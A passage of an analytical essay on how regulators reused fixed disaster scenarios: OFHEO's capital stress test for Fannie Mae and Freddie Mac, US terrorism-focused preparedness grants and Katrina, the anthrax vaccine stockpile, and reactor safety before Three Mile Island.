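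In the copied price path, house prices rose by about 2 percent over the first ten quarters of the test and then fell 11 percent from their peak. Borrowers are most likely to default in the first few years of a loan, so the newest mortgages went through much of their riskiest period while prices were still rising. When the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) described the test to Congress in *The New-Business Assumption in the Risk-Based Capital Rule* (2003), it mentioned only an 11 percent decline over five years and a recovery over the next five.

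The test also became easier to pass during a boom, because the price path was a series of percentage changes applied to current values. When OFHEO (2002) announced the first results, it gave the example of a typical loan made in early 1998 for 95 percent of a home's value, which rising prices had reduced to 72 percent by March 2002. An 11 percent fall in prices would have raised that figure to only about 81 percent (0.72 / 0.89), but it would have raised a new 95 percent loan to 107 percent, more than the house was worth. OFHEO counted the price rise as a sign of low risk. That was true of the older loans if prices were sound, but the calculation could not account for the possibility that a boom makes a larger fall more likely.

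### Twenty-four passes

Both companies passed the first test. Freddie Mac needed $5.7 billion of capital and had $21.4 billion, while Fannie Mae needed $20.2 billion and had $26.3 billion. For both companies, the simple percentage rule required more capital than the stress test. OFHEO's director, Armando Falcon, called the test "a success" and "state-of-the-art".

Based on the figures they reported, the companies passed the test in all 24 quarters that the rule was in force, the last of which ended on 30 June 2008. After OFHEO made Fannie Mae correct its accounts in 2005, the revised figures showed that its capital had been below the fixed minimum in 2002 and 2003, and almost exactly at the stress-test requirement in 2003. On 6 September 2008 the government judged both companies insolvent and took control of them. They eventually received $187.5 billion from the Treasury.

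Some prominent economists had treated a pass as almost complete protection. Stiglitz, Orszag and Orszag (2002), in *Implications of the New Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac Risk-based Capital Standard*, concluded that the risk of default was "effectively zero" if the companies held the capital the test required. Fannie Mae commissioned the study and published it in its own series of papers. To estimate how often conditions as bad as the test's would occur, the economists simulated three million possible futures, using interest rates since 1958 and the companies' loss rates since 1983. None of these futures combined a large change in interest rates that lasted for years with losses at the four-state rate, which came to 9.4 percent of the original loans over a decade. The economists estimated the chance of such conditions at less than one in 500,000, which implied that guaranteeing $1 trillion of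 the companies' debt had an expected cost to the government of at most $2 million.

If a milder scenario could ruin the companies, the rarity of the test's scenario does not show that they are safe. Mortgage losses alone could ruin them, without any large movement in interest rates, and a model that underestimated defaults would set the required capital too low. Stiglitz and colleagues listed errors in the model as a risk and made their conclusion conditional on OFHEO enforcing the test effectively. They also thought that the extra 30 percent of capital would give some protection. Even so, their study is a sophisticated case of scenario reuse, because they assumed that the test was adequate and then used the severity of its scenario as evidence of safety.

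Frame, Gerardi and Willen, economists at the Federal Reserve Banks of Atlanta and Boston, later tested the model itself by applying OFHEO's published equations to a large commercial dataset of mortgages that the companies had held or guaranteed. They looked only at 30-year fixed-rate loans, which made up about 75 percent of the business, so they did not reproduce the full test. To separate errors in the model from errors in the scenario, they first gave the model the house prices and interest rates that actually occurred. Even with these inputs, actual defaults during the crisis were four to five times the forecast. At the end of 2007, for example, the two-year default rate was about 2 percent, while the model had predicted about 0.5 percent.

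Much of the error came from estimating the model on old data. In data from before 2000, a borrower whose loan exceeded 90 percent of the home's value was about four times as likely to default as one whose loan was under 60 percent. In data from the seven years to the end of 2008, the estimated ratio was 16. Re-estimating the model every quarter would have cut the forecasting errors after 2006 by about half. Adding more variables improved the forecasts further. Local unemployment and county-level house prices helped the most, while credit scores and whether borrowers had documented their income made little difference.

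Frame and colleagues then calculated how much capital the companies would have needed for these loans under different versions of the test. They compared the results with 0.45 percent, the minimum the law already required for guarantees.

| Version of the default model | When required capital passes 0.45%, with OFHEO's house prices | The same, with the actual price fall after 2006 | Required capital when the government took over, with OFHEO's house prices |
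|---|---|---|---|
| OFHEO's original | Third quarter of 2008 | Fourth quarter of 2007 | 0.51% |
| Re-estimated every quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 | Almost a year earlier | 1.7% |
| Re-estimated, with added variables | Near the end of 2007 | Second half of 2006 | 3.7% |

An updated model would therefore have shown a shortfall up to a year earlier than the original did. If OFHEO had also used the actual path of house prices, the updated model would have shown one nearly two years before the takeover. National prices fell by almost 18 percent, compared with 11 percent in the test.

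The economists warn against condemning the test just because the real event was worse than the scenario. A regulator could choose a scenario so extreme that the companies could never fail, but the cost might exceed the benefit of added stability. The national fall in house prices was also the largest since the indices began, and it surprised the credit rating agencies too. The economists do think it fair to criticise the test for assuming that prices would rise at first. The default model is harder to excuse than the price path, because new evidence about defaults arrived every quarter.

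That evidence was modest at first. The original model's errors were fairly small between 2002 and 2006, and the re-estimated version began to predict a substantial rise in defaults only in 2005. OFHEO had the data but had not re-estimated the model, so it did not have that prediction. This makes it a less clear case of entrenchment than TEPCO's handling of the 15.7-metre wave estimate. An earlier warning might also have done harm. To rebuild their capital quickly, the companies would have had to sell shares, raise their fees or buy fewer mortgages, and the tighter credit could have made the crisis worse.

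### The loans that the test left out

Even the best version of the model gave little warning before house prices turned. Its results implied that the companies could have survived the same crash two years earlier with no capital, which Frame and colleagues find implausible. They trace this result to the model's assumption that the companies would take on no new business. More than half of the companies' mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007, so a test run in 2005 could not include them.

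This omission was deliberate, and officials had considered evidence against it. In 1991 the Department of Housing and Urban Development ran its own test of a ten-year depression. Both companies survived with their existing loans but failed when the department assumed they kept replacing old loans with new ones on the original terms. Partly because of this result, Congress allowed OFHEO's director to add new business to the test from 2005, after hearing from GAO and CBO.

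In *OFHEO's Risk-Based Capital Stress Test* (2002), GAO advised against including new business in the test. Economists can estimate how borrowers behave from records of many thousands of loans, but they have no comparable way to predict how the managers of two companies would act in a depression. OFHEO would have to guess which mortgages the companies would buy, how they would finance them and what fees they would charge, and those guesses could easily decide whether a company passed. GAO added that neither company included new business in its own long-term models of this kind, and that a more complicated test would be harder for outsiders to reproduce. It wanted OFHEO's examiners to control the risks of new business by monitoring the companies directly.

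CBO made no formal recommendation but leaned the same way. It thought that managers would soon respond to a downturn by raising fees and tightening credit standards, which would make new business profitable. Including those assumed profits in the test could then hide a shortage of capital for the loans already on the books. The companies' earnings supported this concern, as both were making more than 20 percent of their capital each year. But CBO's argument covered only lending after a downturn has begun, not the loans that a company adds at the top of a boom, between one test and the next.

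The regulator of Farmer Mac, a much smaller enterprise that deals in farm mortgages, already used a simpler approach. In its own ten-year test, it assumed that new loans replaced those that borrowers paid off. GAO mentioned this example without evaluating it. The advice from GAO and CBO was defensible, though it left a large gap. Because both gave reasons for discounting the 1991 result, they did not dismiss outlier evidence in the sense used here.

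### Why OFHEO did not update the model

The 1992 act required a regulation "sufficiently specific" for someone other than the director to apply the test in the same way. OFHEO read this strictly. Its acting director, Mark Kinsey, told Congress in 1999 that the model "can't be a black box" and that the proposed regulation set out every equation and parameter needed to reproduce the capital requirement. The regulation therefore contained the estimated parameters, and to change them OFHEO had to publish a proposal, invite comments and issue a new rule.

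OFHEO's *Risk-Based Capital Regulation* (2007), for example, proposed to correct equations that could produce a profit when a borrower defaulted. The test assumed that a company would recover 61 percent of a foreclosed home's estimated value. Suppose a borrower owes $100,000 on a house valued at an estimated $250,000. The company recovers $152,500, spends about $20,000 on foreclosing and selling, and gains about $32,500 before lost interest. A borrower with so much equity would normally sell the house and repay the loan, so one who defaults probably owns a house worth far less than the average price change suggests. Few loans produced such gains when OFHEO chose the formula, but the housing boom greatly increased the number that did.

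Correcting the error would have raised Fannie Mae's requirement at the end of 2006 from $26.9 billion to $36.6 billion and Freddie Mac's from $15.3 billion to $20.7 billion, although both companies would still have passed. OFHEO proposed the change in December 2007, allowed 90 days for comments, and put it into effect on 25 June 2008, five days before the end of the last quarter in which the test applied.

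*Risk-Based Capital Regulation* (2008), the final rule published in the Federal Register, includes the comments. Fannie Mae objected that it had sometimes made money on defaults. Among defaulted loans on homes that had lost more than 15 percent of their value, it had gained on 20 percent of those with the lowest loan-to-value ratios. OFHEO replied that the other 80 percent had produced losses, and kept the correction. Freddie Mac supported the correction, even though it raised the company's own capital requirement. An association of mortgage insurers also supported it and asked OFHEO to distinguish subprime and other unconventional mortgages from safer ones. OFHEO welcomed the suggestion for a possible future rule but said it was outside the scope of this one. OFHEO thus had a legitimate procedural reason to postpone a question about the riskiest loans, less than three months before the companies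 failed.

Formal rulemaking does not fully explain why the default model stayed old, though. OFHEO had amended the regulation five times before the 2007 proposal, and the correction took effect less than seven months after it was proposed. OFHEO could have published new default numbers the same way, at least occasionally.

Frame and colleagues think politics made the difference. OFHEO needed Congress to approve its budget every year, and the companies had many allies there. Between 1998 and 2007 they spent $172.4 million on lobbying, and their employees gave another $16.5 million in campaign contributions. Fannie Mae also ran more than 50 "partnership offices" around the country, often with former congressional aides on staff. When OFHEO investigated Fannie Mae's accounting, the initial authorisation for OFHEO's 2005 budget included a provision withholding the money until Falcon was replaced.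 OFHEO also had fewer powers than bank regulators. It could not remove a company's directors, close a failed company through receivership or sue on its own behalf.

This is strong evidence that OFHEO had reason to be cautious, but weaker evidence that caution kept it from re-estimating the model. The economists infer from these pressures that the staff would have avoided changes that hurt the companies, but they do not cite an official who wanted to re-estimate the model and was stopped. OFHEO was also willing to confront Fannie Mae over its accounts, and it overruled the company's objection in 2008. The co-dependence was indirect, because the companies needed OFHEO to certify their capital as adequate, while OFHEO needed money from a Congress that the companies could influence. Unlike Japan's nuclear regulator, OFHEO had its own analysis. Named-threat budgets played no part, since a company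 can use its capital to absorb any kind of loss.

### A published test and a revisable one

Publishing the whole test let companies plan for the requirement and investors check it, and it stopped the regulator from quietly relaxing the rules for a favoured firm. It also let Frame and colleagues reconstruct the failure years later from the original equations.

But the companies had copies of the test too, and built it into their business planning. OFHEO presented this as a benefit, because a company could lower its capital requirement by reducing its risks. In the three years after the agency proposed the rule, Fannie Mae's volume of derivatives, contracts that can protect against changes in interest rates, rose by 172 percent and Freddie Mac's by 248 percent. OFHEO credited this hedging with helping both companies to pass. The hedging may have given real protection against interest-rate changes,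 which the test measured in detail, but it did nothing to protect against a fall in house prices. Frame and colleagues argue that full disclosure turned the test into a compliance exercise, giving the companies less reason to invest in their own risk management and allowing them to take risks that the model captured poorly.

A secret test would be harder to game and easier to revise, but outsiders could not tell whether a revision reflected new evidence or pressure from the industry. The companies would also find it harder to plan, because their capital requirement could change without warning. A regulator can avoid part of this dilemma by publishing a procedure for updating the numbers. The 1992 act did this for interest rates by tying the size of the shock to average yields in the months and years before each test. OFHEO could in principle have announced that it would re-estimate the default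 model every year from the latest seven years of loans.

The first obstacle was that the act required the regulation to contain the test's variables and parameters, and it is unclear whether a procedure for calculating them would have met that requirement. The second was that outsiders would have needed the loan records to check the new numbers, and Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac did not release them at that time.

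## American preparedness money after 2001: terrorism grants and the anthrax stockpile

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress gave American emergency planners large sums, but mostly for one kind of disaster. This left them less freedom than TEPCO, which could have bought watertight doors with its own money, or Fannie Mae, which could use its capital to absorb any kind of loss. For example, one programme paid police, fire and health departments to prepare for terrorism, and another bought anthrax vaccine for the national medical stockpile.

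### The grants and the fifteen scenarios

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) opened in 2003 and absorbed the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which leads the federal response to disasters. *Homeland Security* (2005), a Government Accountability Office (GAO) report issued seven weeks before Hurricane Katrina, found that DHS agencies had awarded state and local governments $11.3 billion over four years, primarily to deal with terrorism. GAO also split its figures for each year's appropriations into terrorism grants and "all-hazards" grants, which recipients could use for other disasters too.

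| Fiscal year | Terrorism grants ($ million) | All-hazards grants ($ million) | Terrorism share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 130 | 103 | 56% |
| 2002 | roughly half of 941 | roughly half of 941 | roughly half |
| 2003 | 2,500 | 918 | 73% |
| 2004 | 2,925 | 1,000 | 75% |
| 2005 | 2,385 | 960 | 71% |
| 2006 (proposed) | 2,640 | 720 | 79% |

All-hazards grants grew about ninefold between 2001 and 2005, so terrorism grants did not simply replace them. But $715 million of the $960 million in all-hazards grants in 2005 went to fire departments, mainly for fire protection. The grant for general emergency planning received $180 million, about 5 percent of all preparedness grant money.

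The laws behind the three largest programmes required recipients to spend the money on preparing for terrorism. But a presidential directive of December 2003 required DHS to set a national preparedness goal covering every kind of disaster, though with special emphasis on terrorism. To write the goal, DHS started from 15 national planning scenarios drawn up by the Homeland Security Council, which advised the president. Twelve were terrorist attacks, including a nuclear explosion, an anthrax release and a cyber attack on banks. The other three were an earthquake, a hurricane and an influenza pandemic.

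The council left out industrial accidents and floods, the country's most frequent natural disaster. DHS told GAO that the council had excluded events for which it thought the country already had well-tested capabilities, and events that needed only part of the response to one of the 15 scenarios. Officials added that they worried less about natural disasters because they had long experience and actuarial data to plan with. *The National Preparedness System* (Bea 2005), an analysis for Congress, quotes a similar reason from the draft goal, which gave priority to weapons of mass destruction as the gravest threat and the one for which the country was least ready.

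This is a sensible way to allocate additional money, provided someone checks whether the country is ready for everything else. Some state and local officials doubted that the scenarios reflected any assessment of risk. DHS replied that it did not need to rank the scenarios because it used them only to work out what responders must be able to do.

In Bea's summary, the pandemic scenario had 87,000 projected deaths, more than any attack for which the summary gives a death toll. The hurricane scenario, a Category 5 storm striking a major city, had 1,000 projected deaths and a million evacuees, but economic damage only in the "millions of dollars".

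### From a scenario to a condition for money

To turn the scenarios into requirements, DHS staff listed what governments would have to do in each one, consulted responders and removed duplicates. This produced a Universal Task List of more than 1,600 tasks. The staff then picked out about 300 critical tasks, those needed to save lives, prevent serious damage or carry out an essential part of the mission, and grouped them into 36 "target capabilities". In the pandemic scenario, for example, the need to give preventive drugs to a whole population led to a task of carrying out local and state drug-distribution plans, and then to a capability called mass prophylaxis.

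The president's directive required states to adopt strategies consistent with the national goal by the end of September 2005 to remain eligible for federal preparedness money. Bea put the amount at stake in 2005 at roughly $3.6 billion, and noted that poor and rural areas might lose money because they could not afford to meet the new standards. No single town had to perform every task, since neighbours could share equipment and staff.

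DHS intended the same task list to guide training, exercises and their evaluation. Its 2005 grant rules also required the exercises it funded to use a terrorism-related scenario. This encouraged states to reuse scenarios, since they could cite the exercise results as proof of general readiness.

The final list of capabilities, however, was much broader than the scenarios. GAO found that 30 of the 36 capabilities applied to all hazards. Of the other six, five concerned preventing attacks, for instance through intelligence work, and one concerned protecting critical infrastructure. DHS estimated that about 80 percent of the necessary tasks were the same whatever the scenario. One expert told GAO that responders at the Pentagon on 11 September had faced a plane crash, a building fire, a collapsed structure, a crime scene and a crowd, all of which they already knew how to handle.

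That is good evidence that planning for terrorism did not leave responders with useless skills, but weaker evidence that they were ready for a large hurricane, because two disasters can require the same capability in very different amounts. A city that can shelter a few thousand people after a bombing has the capability called mass care, but a flood that drives out most of its population may overwhelm it. GAO did not assess whether the scenarios, or the tasks and capabilities derived from them, were the right ones.

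### What local responders told the auditors

GAO interviewed 69 police, fire, medical and other departments in ten states, along with state emergency managers. It did not choose the departments at random, so their answers do not represent the whole country. Of the 39 departments that answered a question about DHS's training, exercises and grants, 31 disagreed that these focused on all hazards. Officials in ten departments said they were much more likely to face hurricanes, floods or wildfires than an attack with weapons of mass destruction. More than half of the 69 departments wanted more flexibility to use grants for the events they expected.

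Many had found ways to make the money useful. They preferred equipment that also worked in everyday emergencies, partly so that crews would stay practised with it and partly to keep it from "rotting on the shelf", as one official put it. DHS said it had always allowed such dual use and had encouraged it more openly for 2005, although most of its assistance still had to support tasks related to terrorism.

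The responders' complaints were only a partial case against the programme. Twelve departments named radiological and biological attacks among the events for which they felt least prepared, much as DHS had argued. Fire chiefs also judge what is likely from local experience, which is a poor guide to rare attacks. But recipients created a separate problem by concentrating the grants on equipment, which made up about three-quarters of planned spending under the two largest programmes in 2004. Planning, the next largest category, took about 10 percent.

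### Hurricane Pam

New Orleans lies largely below sea level, and its levees can trap floodwater inside the city. Planners took new interest in this danger after Hurricane Georges narrowly missed the city in 1998. *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of the Senate's 2006 report on Katrina, describes what followed. In August 2000 a Louisiana official asked FEMA to pay for a plan for a catastrophic hurricane, and FEMA did not respond. A new FEMA director took up the idea in 2001, and a contractor received $97,000 to gather information. The work then moved in "starts and stops" because of budget problems, disputes over its scope and the transfer of FEMA staff to homeland security.

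Money for the plan itself arrived in 2004, with a deadline for spending it. Planners normally write a plan and then test it, but these planners had only about six weeks, so they designed an exercise that would produce the plan. In July 2004 more than 300 people from federal, state, local and voluntary bodies spent a week working through an imaginary storm called Hurricane Pam. In the scenario, a slow-moving Category 3 hurricane flooded the city and killed 67,000 people. Several hundred thousand people still in the city had to leave after landfall, and hospitals ran out of generator fuel.

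Katrina killed fewer than 2,000 people, fewer than the Hurricane Pam exercise had projected, but the exercise was close to the real event in most other ways. Its planners had also drawn on local knowledge by consulting hurricane researchers at Louisiana State University, whereas the national hurricane scenario described no particular city.

FEMA had scaled back the exercise to save money, and the planners left out the evacuation before landfall. FEMA witnesses told the Senate that other studies and plans already covered evacuation. But Government Executive's *Funding shortfalls cited for setbacks in storm response drill* (2006) reports that Senator Susan Collins, whose committee ran the inquiry, said the states had planned to simulate an evacuation and a more severe storm, and gave up both because of the cuts.

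The exercise produced a 120-page draft within two weeks. A follow-up session planned for September 2004 did not take place because FEMA could not find $15,000 for travel. FEMA officials often blamed such shortages on "DHS taxes", their name for money the new department took from its agencies' budgets. The session on transport finally met in late July 2005. Its participants wanted governments to have 600 buses and 1,200 drivers in place 50 hours before landfall, and reported that planning to move people was less than 10 percent complete. The contractor delivered a hurried draft of the transport plan on 27 August, two days before Katrina struck.

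Congress appropriated almost $2.4 billion for terrorism grants in the same fiscal year that the cancelled session's follow-up work was planned for. FEMA could not simply draw on that money because it belonged to a different programme with its own purpose. FEMA's staff already accepted that New Orleans might flood, and an official had briefed the White House on the danger in late 2003. People who could act had the evidence, but the hazard had no secure budget of its own.

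The drafts helped even though they were unfinished. Rescuers used a method from the workshops in which boats and helicopters took people to nearby dry ground, and others were then to carry them to medical stations. The second stage often failed for lack of transport. *Hurricane Katrina*, the full Senate report, credits officials who used the drafts with some success, but concludes that many of the exercise's warnings went unheeded.

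### How far the grant rules contributed to the failures in Katrina

The most direct evidence comes from *A Failure of Initiative*, a House select committee's 2006 report. Terry Ebbert, who directed homeland security for New Orleans, had asked to buy inexpensive flat-bottomed boats for police and firefighters to use in flood rescues. The request failed because DHS's rules did not allow them. Alabama officials took part in about 50 exercises a year and said that federal restrictions forced almost all of the exercises to include a terrorist threat.

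Former DHS grant officials disputed this account. Suzanne Mencer, who had run the office responsible, said that a city could buy equipment for natural disasters if it would also serve in an attack, and that local officials often read the wording too narrowly. A former colleague pointed to more than $1 billion of dual-use equipment in 2004, mostly radios and other communications equipment. The committee accepted that a terrorism purpose did not rule out other uses.

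GAO's comparison of disasters paired floods with the sabotage of dams and dikes, so the wording might have let an official justify Ebbert's boats as preparation for an attack on the levees. The committee found that local officials sometimes added a weapon of mass destruction to an exercise as little more than a pretext for practising an evacuation. A rule that works only when applicants disguise their purpose favours those who know how to write the application, and it leaves less time for rehearsing the parts of a flood that would not occur in an attack.

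Boats would have saved time and perhaps lives, but they would not have solved the largest transport problem. At the July 2005 workshop, the city's emergency chief said that the city had reserved buses but lacked qualified drivers and had not finished negotiating with other transport companies. No level of government followed through. Terrorism grants didn't prevent anyone from signing those contracts, and Louisiana could have paid the $15,000 for the postponed session from its own funds.

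The shift towards terrorism probably did more harm than the purchasing rules. Congress had split preparedness between FEMA and an office that came from the Justice Department and had close ties to law enforcement. In 2003 the secretary of homeland security moved most remaining grant programmes to that office, over the objections of FEMA's director, Michael Brown. Brown later complained that joining DHS had permanently cut FEMA's basic operating budget by 14.8 percent. He had an interest in blaming the department after the storm, but he had identified weaknesses in areas such as logistics and staffing by March 2005. The committee also found that FEMA had lost many of its experienced disaster specialists since 2002, and emergency managers told it that the national response teams lacked money for training and equipment.

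According to the Select Committee, DHS thought the special procedures for sending help quickly in the government's plan for catastrophes applied only to events with little or no notice. Forecasters had warned of Katrina days ahead, so under this interpretation the procedures did not apply. The plan said only that a catastrophe might come without warning. DHS's interpretation suits a surprise attack much better than a hurricane, but there is no direct evidence that it came from planning for terrorism.

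Early press coverage linked the failures more directly to DHS's priorities. Nextgov's *First responders criticize fed priorities* suggested that the federal response might have been predictable from GAO's interviews, though it also predicted years of argument about how much DHS's policies had mattered. The size of the storm also mattered. The House committee thought that parts of FEMA's response were larger than any before, and that FEMA might have coped with a lesser disaster. The grant rules were a fairly small cause of the failures, and FEMA's loss of staff, money and planning work was a larger one.

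### What the 2006 reform changed

The first change came in the grant guidance for 2006, which let states spend the main grant on preparing for catastrophes such as hurricanes and pandemics, as long as the same activities also built capabilities related to terrorism. In October 2006 Congress went further with the Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act. *Homeland Security* (Jenkins 2007), a GAO director's testimony, describes the act's main provisions. FEMA remained inside DHS but became a distinct entity and took back much of the preparedness work. Its head reported directly to the secretary, who could no longer substantially reduce FEMA's functions without new legislation. The act also made FEMA responsible for a national system based on risk.

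This corrected the organisational split more clearly than the budget. A 2007 law kept terrorism as the purpose of the main state and city grants, but confirmed that recipients could use them to prepare for other disasters if the work also helped them prepare for terrorism. FEMA also took years to turn its new responsibilities into plans. GAO's *National Preparedness* (2009) found 49 of 72 response plans incomplete, including several for catastrophes. Federal and state participants did not systematically check whether anyone had corrected the faults that exercises revealed. GAO's *National Preparedness* (2020) credited the system and its grants with building some capabilities but still found gaps.

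### Anthrax vaccine and respirators

In the autumn of 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores to news organisations and two senators, killing five people and making 17 others ill. The federal government already had a store of medicines for emergencies, now called the Strategic National Stockpile, but pharmaceutical companies had little reason to develop drugs and vaccines against weapons such as anthrax. Almost nobody would buy them in an ordinary year, and it would be too late to start developing them after an attack.

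Project BioShield was designed to solve this problem. Congress set aside about $5.6 billion for ten years, and the Project BioShield Act of 2004 set the rules for spending it. First, the secretary of homeland security must find that a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear agent poses a material threat to the population, serious enough to affect national security. The health secretary must then decide that a countermeasure is needed and that a particular product is suitable, and must consider whether the product has a significant commercial market. The government can then promise to buy the product before regulators have licensed it, paying most of the price on delivery.

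The first step limits BioShield money to threats that DHS has named, so a natural disease does not qualify merely because it could kill many people. Ebola qualified because DHS had determined in 2006 that it was a material threat, and in 2017 the government used BioShield money to buy Ebola vaccines and treatments. DHS had made no such determination for the new coronavirus in 2020, so Congress paid for the response with emergency appropriations.

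BioShield's first large contract, worth $877.5 million, was for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine from a small company, VaxGen. The government cancelled it in 2006 after VaxGen missed a deadline to begin a clinical trial. This left one main supplier, Emergent BioSolutions, which made the older licensed vaccine, BioThrax. The government bought the early BioThrax doses with BioShield money and many later ones with the stockpile's annual budget. A five-year contract in 2011 covered up to 44.75 million doses for as much as $1.25 billion.

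A 2021 New York Times investigation found that for most of the preceding decade, nearly half of the stockpile's annual budget of about $500 million had gone to Emergent's anthrax vaccines. During the 2009 influenza pandemic, the stockpile sent out about 85 million N95 respirators, close-fitting masks that filter the air. The government had bought them largely with special pandemic funding, and it did not replace most of them when that money ran out. In early 2020 the stockpile had about 12 million left.

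Replacing all 85 million respirators at a dollar each, which was probably more than the bulk price before 2020, would have cost less than half of a typical year's spending on anthrax vaccine. It would not have ended the shortage, because 85 million is only about 2.4 percent of the 3.5 billion respirators that health officials estimated the country might need in a severe pandemic.

The stockpile's managers had a reasonable argument for their choice. Hospitals could normally buy masks from ordinary suppliers, but only the government would maintain a large supply of anthrax vaccine. Anthrax had also been used in an actual attack in 2001, and its spores are stable enough to store and spread. The assumption about masks was the weak point, because a commercial market that can supply one region's hospitals in a bad influenza season fails when hospitals all over the world want the same product in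 the same month. The 2009 pandemic had given some warning of this.

The stockpile's priorities changed after the coronavirus arrived. By January 2022 it held more than 750 million N95 respirators, and the government offered 400 million of them to the public. The stockpile's annual appropriation rose from $705 million in fiscal 2020 to $980 million in fiscal 2024, and Congress kept it near that level for 2025. Anthrax remained on the list of threats, and in 2023 regulators licensed Emergent's newer vaccine, which the government had already begun to buy. Emergency money had again paid for most of the new respirators, so the same gap could reopen as they expire.

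### Who defends a named-threat budget

Emergent had few other customers for its anthrax vaccine, so its income from the product depended on anthrax remaining a high priority for the government. The company lobbied for that money, as one would expect, but it also had a serious argument for continued purchases. Vaccine doses expire, so the government must keep buying them just to maintain its supply. If it stops, the only factory may close, and reopening it after an attack would take too long. Each purchase therefore creates a reason for the next one, even if the threat has not grown.

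Grant recipients became dependent in a similar way. Of the 69 departments that GAO visited, 59 named multi-year funding among their main difficulties, and officials in one place said they could not maintain their new equipment without further DHS help. The main grant programme also guaranteed every state at least 0.75 percent of the money, which took up 40 percent of the total in 2005 and gave officials in every state a reason to want the programme to continue. The Heritage Foundation later complained in *Are We Prepared?* that more than a third of 31 high-risk cities had received less than Wyoming. Grants had by then totalled $40 billion over 11 years, and the foundation wanted Congress to concentrate the money on places at greater risk of terrorism.

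However, grantees and suppliers had different interests. A fire department could use a radio or a rescue truck in any disaster, and many departments defended the funding while asking DHS to loosen the restrictions on its use. An anthrax vaccine is useful only against anthrax, so its maker has to argue that the threat remains serious as well as defend the budget. The office that runs a programme may have the same problem if its staff specialise in that programme's threat.

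GAO found that in July 2005 DHS was still awarding grants without a sound way of weighing risks against one another. The department therefore could not tell whether the grants were going to the right threats, and it did not expect its planned system for balancing investments to be fully working before 2008. None of this means that the threat is imaginary or the budget too large.

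## Two regimes that changed their scenario: reactor licensing after Three Mile Island and Japan's Tokai earthquake law

Katrina led Congress to loosen the American grant rules, but the rules still gave priority to terrorism. Two other regimes went further and stopped relying on their founding scenario. American nuclear regulators did this after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and Japan's government did it in 2017, when it gave up its plan to warn the public before one particular great earthquake struck.

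### The largest pipe break

Reactor fuel gives off heat even after the reactor shuts down, so it will melt if the cooling water drains away. The worst leak that American designers planned for was the sudden, complete break of one of the largest cooling pipes. *No Undue Risk*, a history published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes how the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), looked for safety mainly in hardware. The AEC had little operating experience and limited computing power, so it required large safety margins against a few design-basis accidents.

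Concentrating on the largest break made sense because it empties the reactor within seconds, so the emergency pumps and tanks have to deliver the most water in the least time. Equipment that can do this should have capacity to spare for a smaller leak. Companies did calculate the effects of breaks of several sizes, but they assumed the pumps would start automatically and nobody would turn them off.

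After a small break, the pressure in the reactor falls slowly, so the big low-pressure pumps cannot force water in and the core depends on smaller high-pressure ones. The water may take an hour or more to drain, which gives the operators time to make a bad decision. Operators of pressurised-water reactors judged the amount of water in the reactor from the level in the pressuriser, a tank that controls the pressure of the cooling circuit. If the leak is at the top of that tank, steam forming elsewhere pushes water up into it, and the level can rise while the reactor is losing water.

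The AEC did respond to evidence about large breaks. When tests and computer models suggested that emergency cooling might not always work, it held long and bitter hearings, and in 1973 it adopted criteria so strict that some manufacturers redesigned their fuel and one utility closed an old plant. Critics said that the AEC could not regulate an industry it was also supposed to promote. Congress agreed, and in January 1975 it gave regulation to the new, independent NRC, with a research office protected by law. The reform removed an obvious source of co-dependence, but the NRC still concentrated on large breaks.

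### The warnings before Three Mile Island

The Reactor Safety Study, led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, came out the same year. Rasmussen's team used probabilistic risk assessment, which starts from an initial fault and estimates how likely each successive safety system is to work. If a fault occurs once in 1,000 years of operation, and the systems that should contain it fail once in 100 attempts, it will damage the core once in 100,000 years. The team estimated that a break more than six inches wide would happen about once in 10,000 reactor-years, and one between half an inch and two inches about once in 1,000. If emergency cooling were equally reliable in both cases, small breaks would cause ten times as many meltdowns. The team concluded that small breaks, routine disturbances and human error contributed more to the risk than the large break did.

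A group led by the physicist Harold Lewis reviewed the study in September 1978 and thought that Rasmussen's team had badly understated the uncertainty of its numbers. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. But the Lewis group approved of the method, and complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not reflect what the study had revealed about small breaks and human error. Doubts about the total risk were a poor reason to ignore the study's ranking of risks. According to a record published by the NRC, its staff came to think that equipment failed somewhat more often than the study had assumed, which might triple the best estimate of the likelihood of core melt.

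Meanwhile, an actual small leak had occurred at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant built by Babcock & Wilcox. On 24 September 1977, a relief valve on top of the pressuriser stuck open. When the operators saw the water level rise, they shut off the high-pressure pumps. They took about twenty minutes to notice the open valve and close another one behind it. The reactor was running at 9 percent of full power with almost new fuel, and suffered no damage.

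In February 1978 Bert Dunn, who managed the analysis of emergency cooling at Babcock & Wilcox, told the company's licensing manager that operators must keep the pumps at full flow until the flow could make up for the reactor's heat (Dunn 1978, *Operator Interruption of High Pressure Injection*). He thought the same mistake at full power would quite possibly have uncovered the core, and he proposed a rule for when operators could safely stop the pumps. Colleagues who dealt with customers worried that the rule might lead operators to fill the whole system with water. They asked for an answer but got no clear one, and the company sent the plants no new instructions before the accident.

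An NRC official had pointed out the same possible mistake in January 1978, but the agency didn't notify the utilities either. James Creswell, an NRC inspector who had pursued the Davis-Besse incident for months, took his concerns to two of the commissioners on 22 March 1979, six days before the accident. The agency's reactor safeguards committee found that none of the groups it had invited had analysed the incident with the methods of the Reactor Safety Study, so it assigned that analysis to three of its own fellows.

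This differs from the dismissal of outlier evidence, because nobody seems to have examined Dunn's argument and rejected it. The warning stalled between departments that were not responsible for acting on it. After the accident, newspapers reported that the company's analyses might have prevented it or made it much less serious if operators had received them in time. The NRC responded to that claim in *B&W Analyses of the September 24, 1977 Accident at Davis-Besse*.

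### The accident and the Kemeny Commission

On 28 March 1979 the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at Three Mile Island's second reactor, also a Babcock & Wilcox design. The relief valve opened to lower the pressure and stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Within five minutes the operators had cut back the high-pressure pumps, because they had been trained to keep the pressuriser from filling up. Water escaped for more than two hours, and about half of the core melted. The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* says the radiation releases were too small to have had detectable effects on health.

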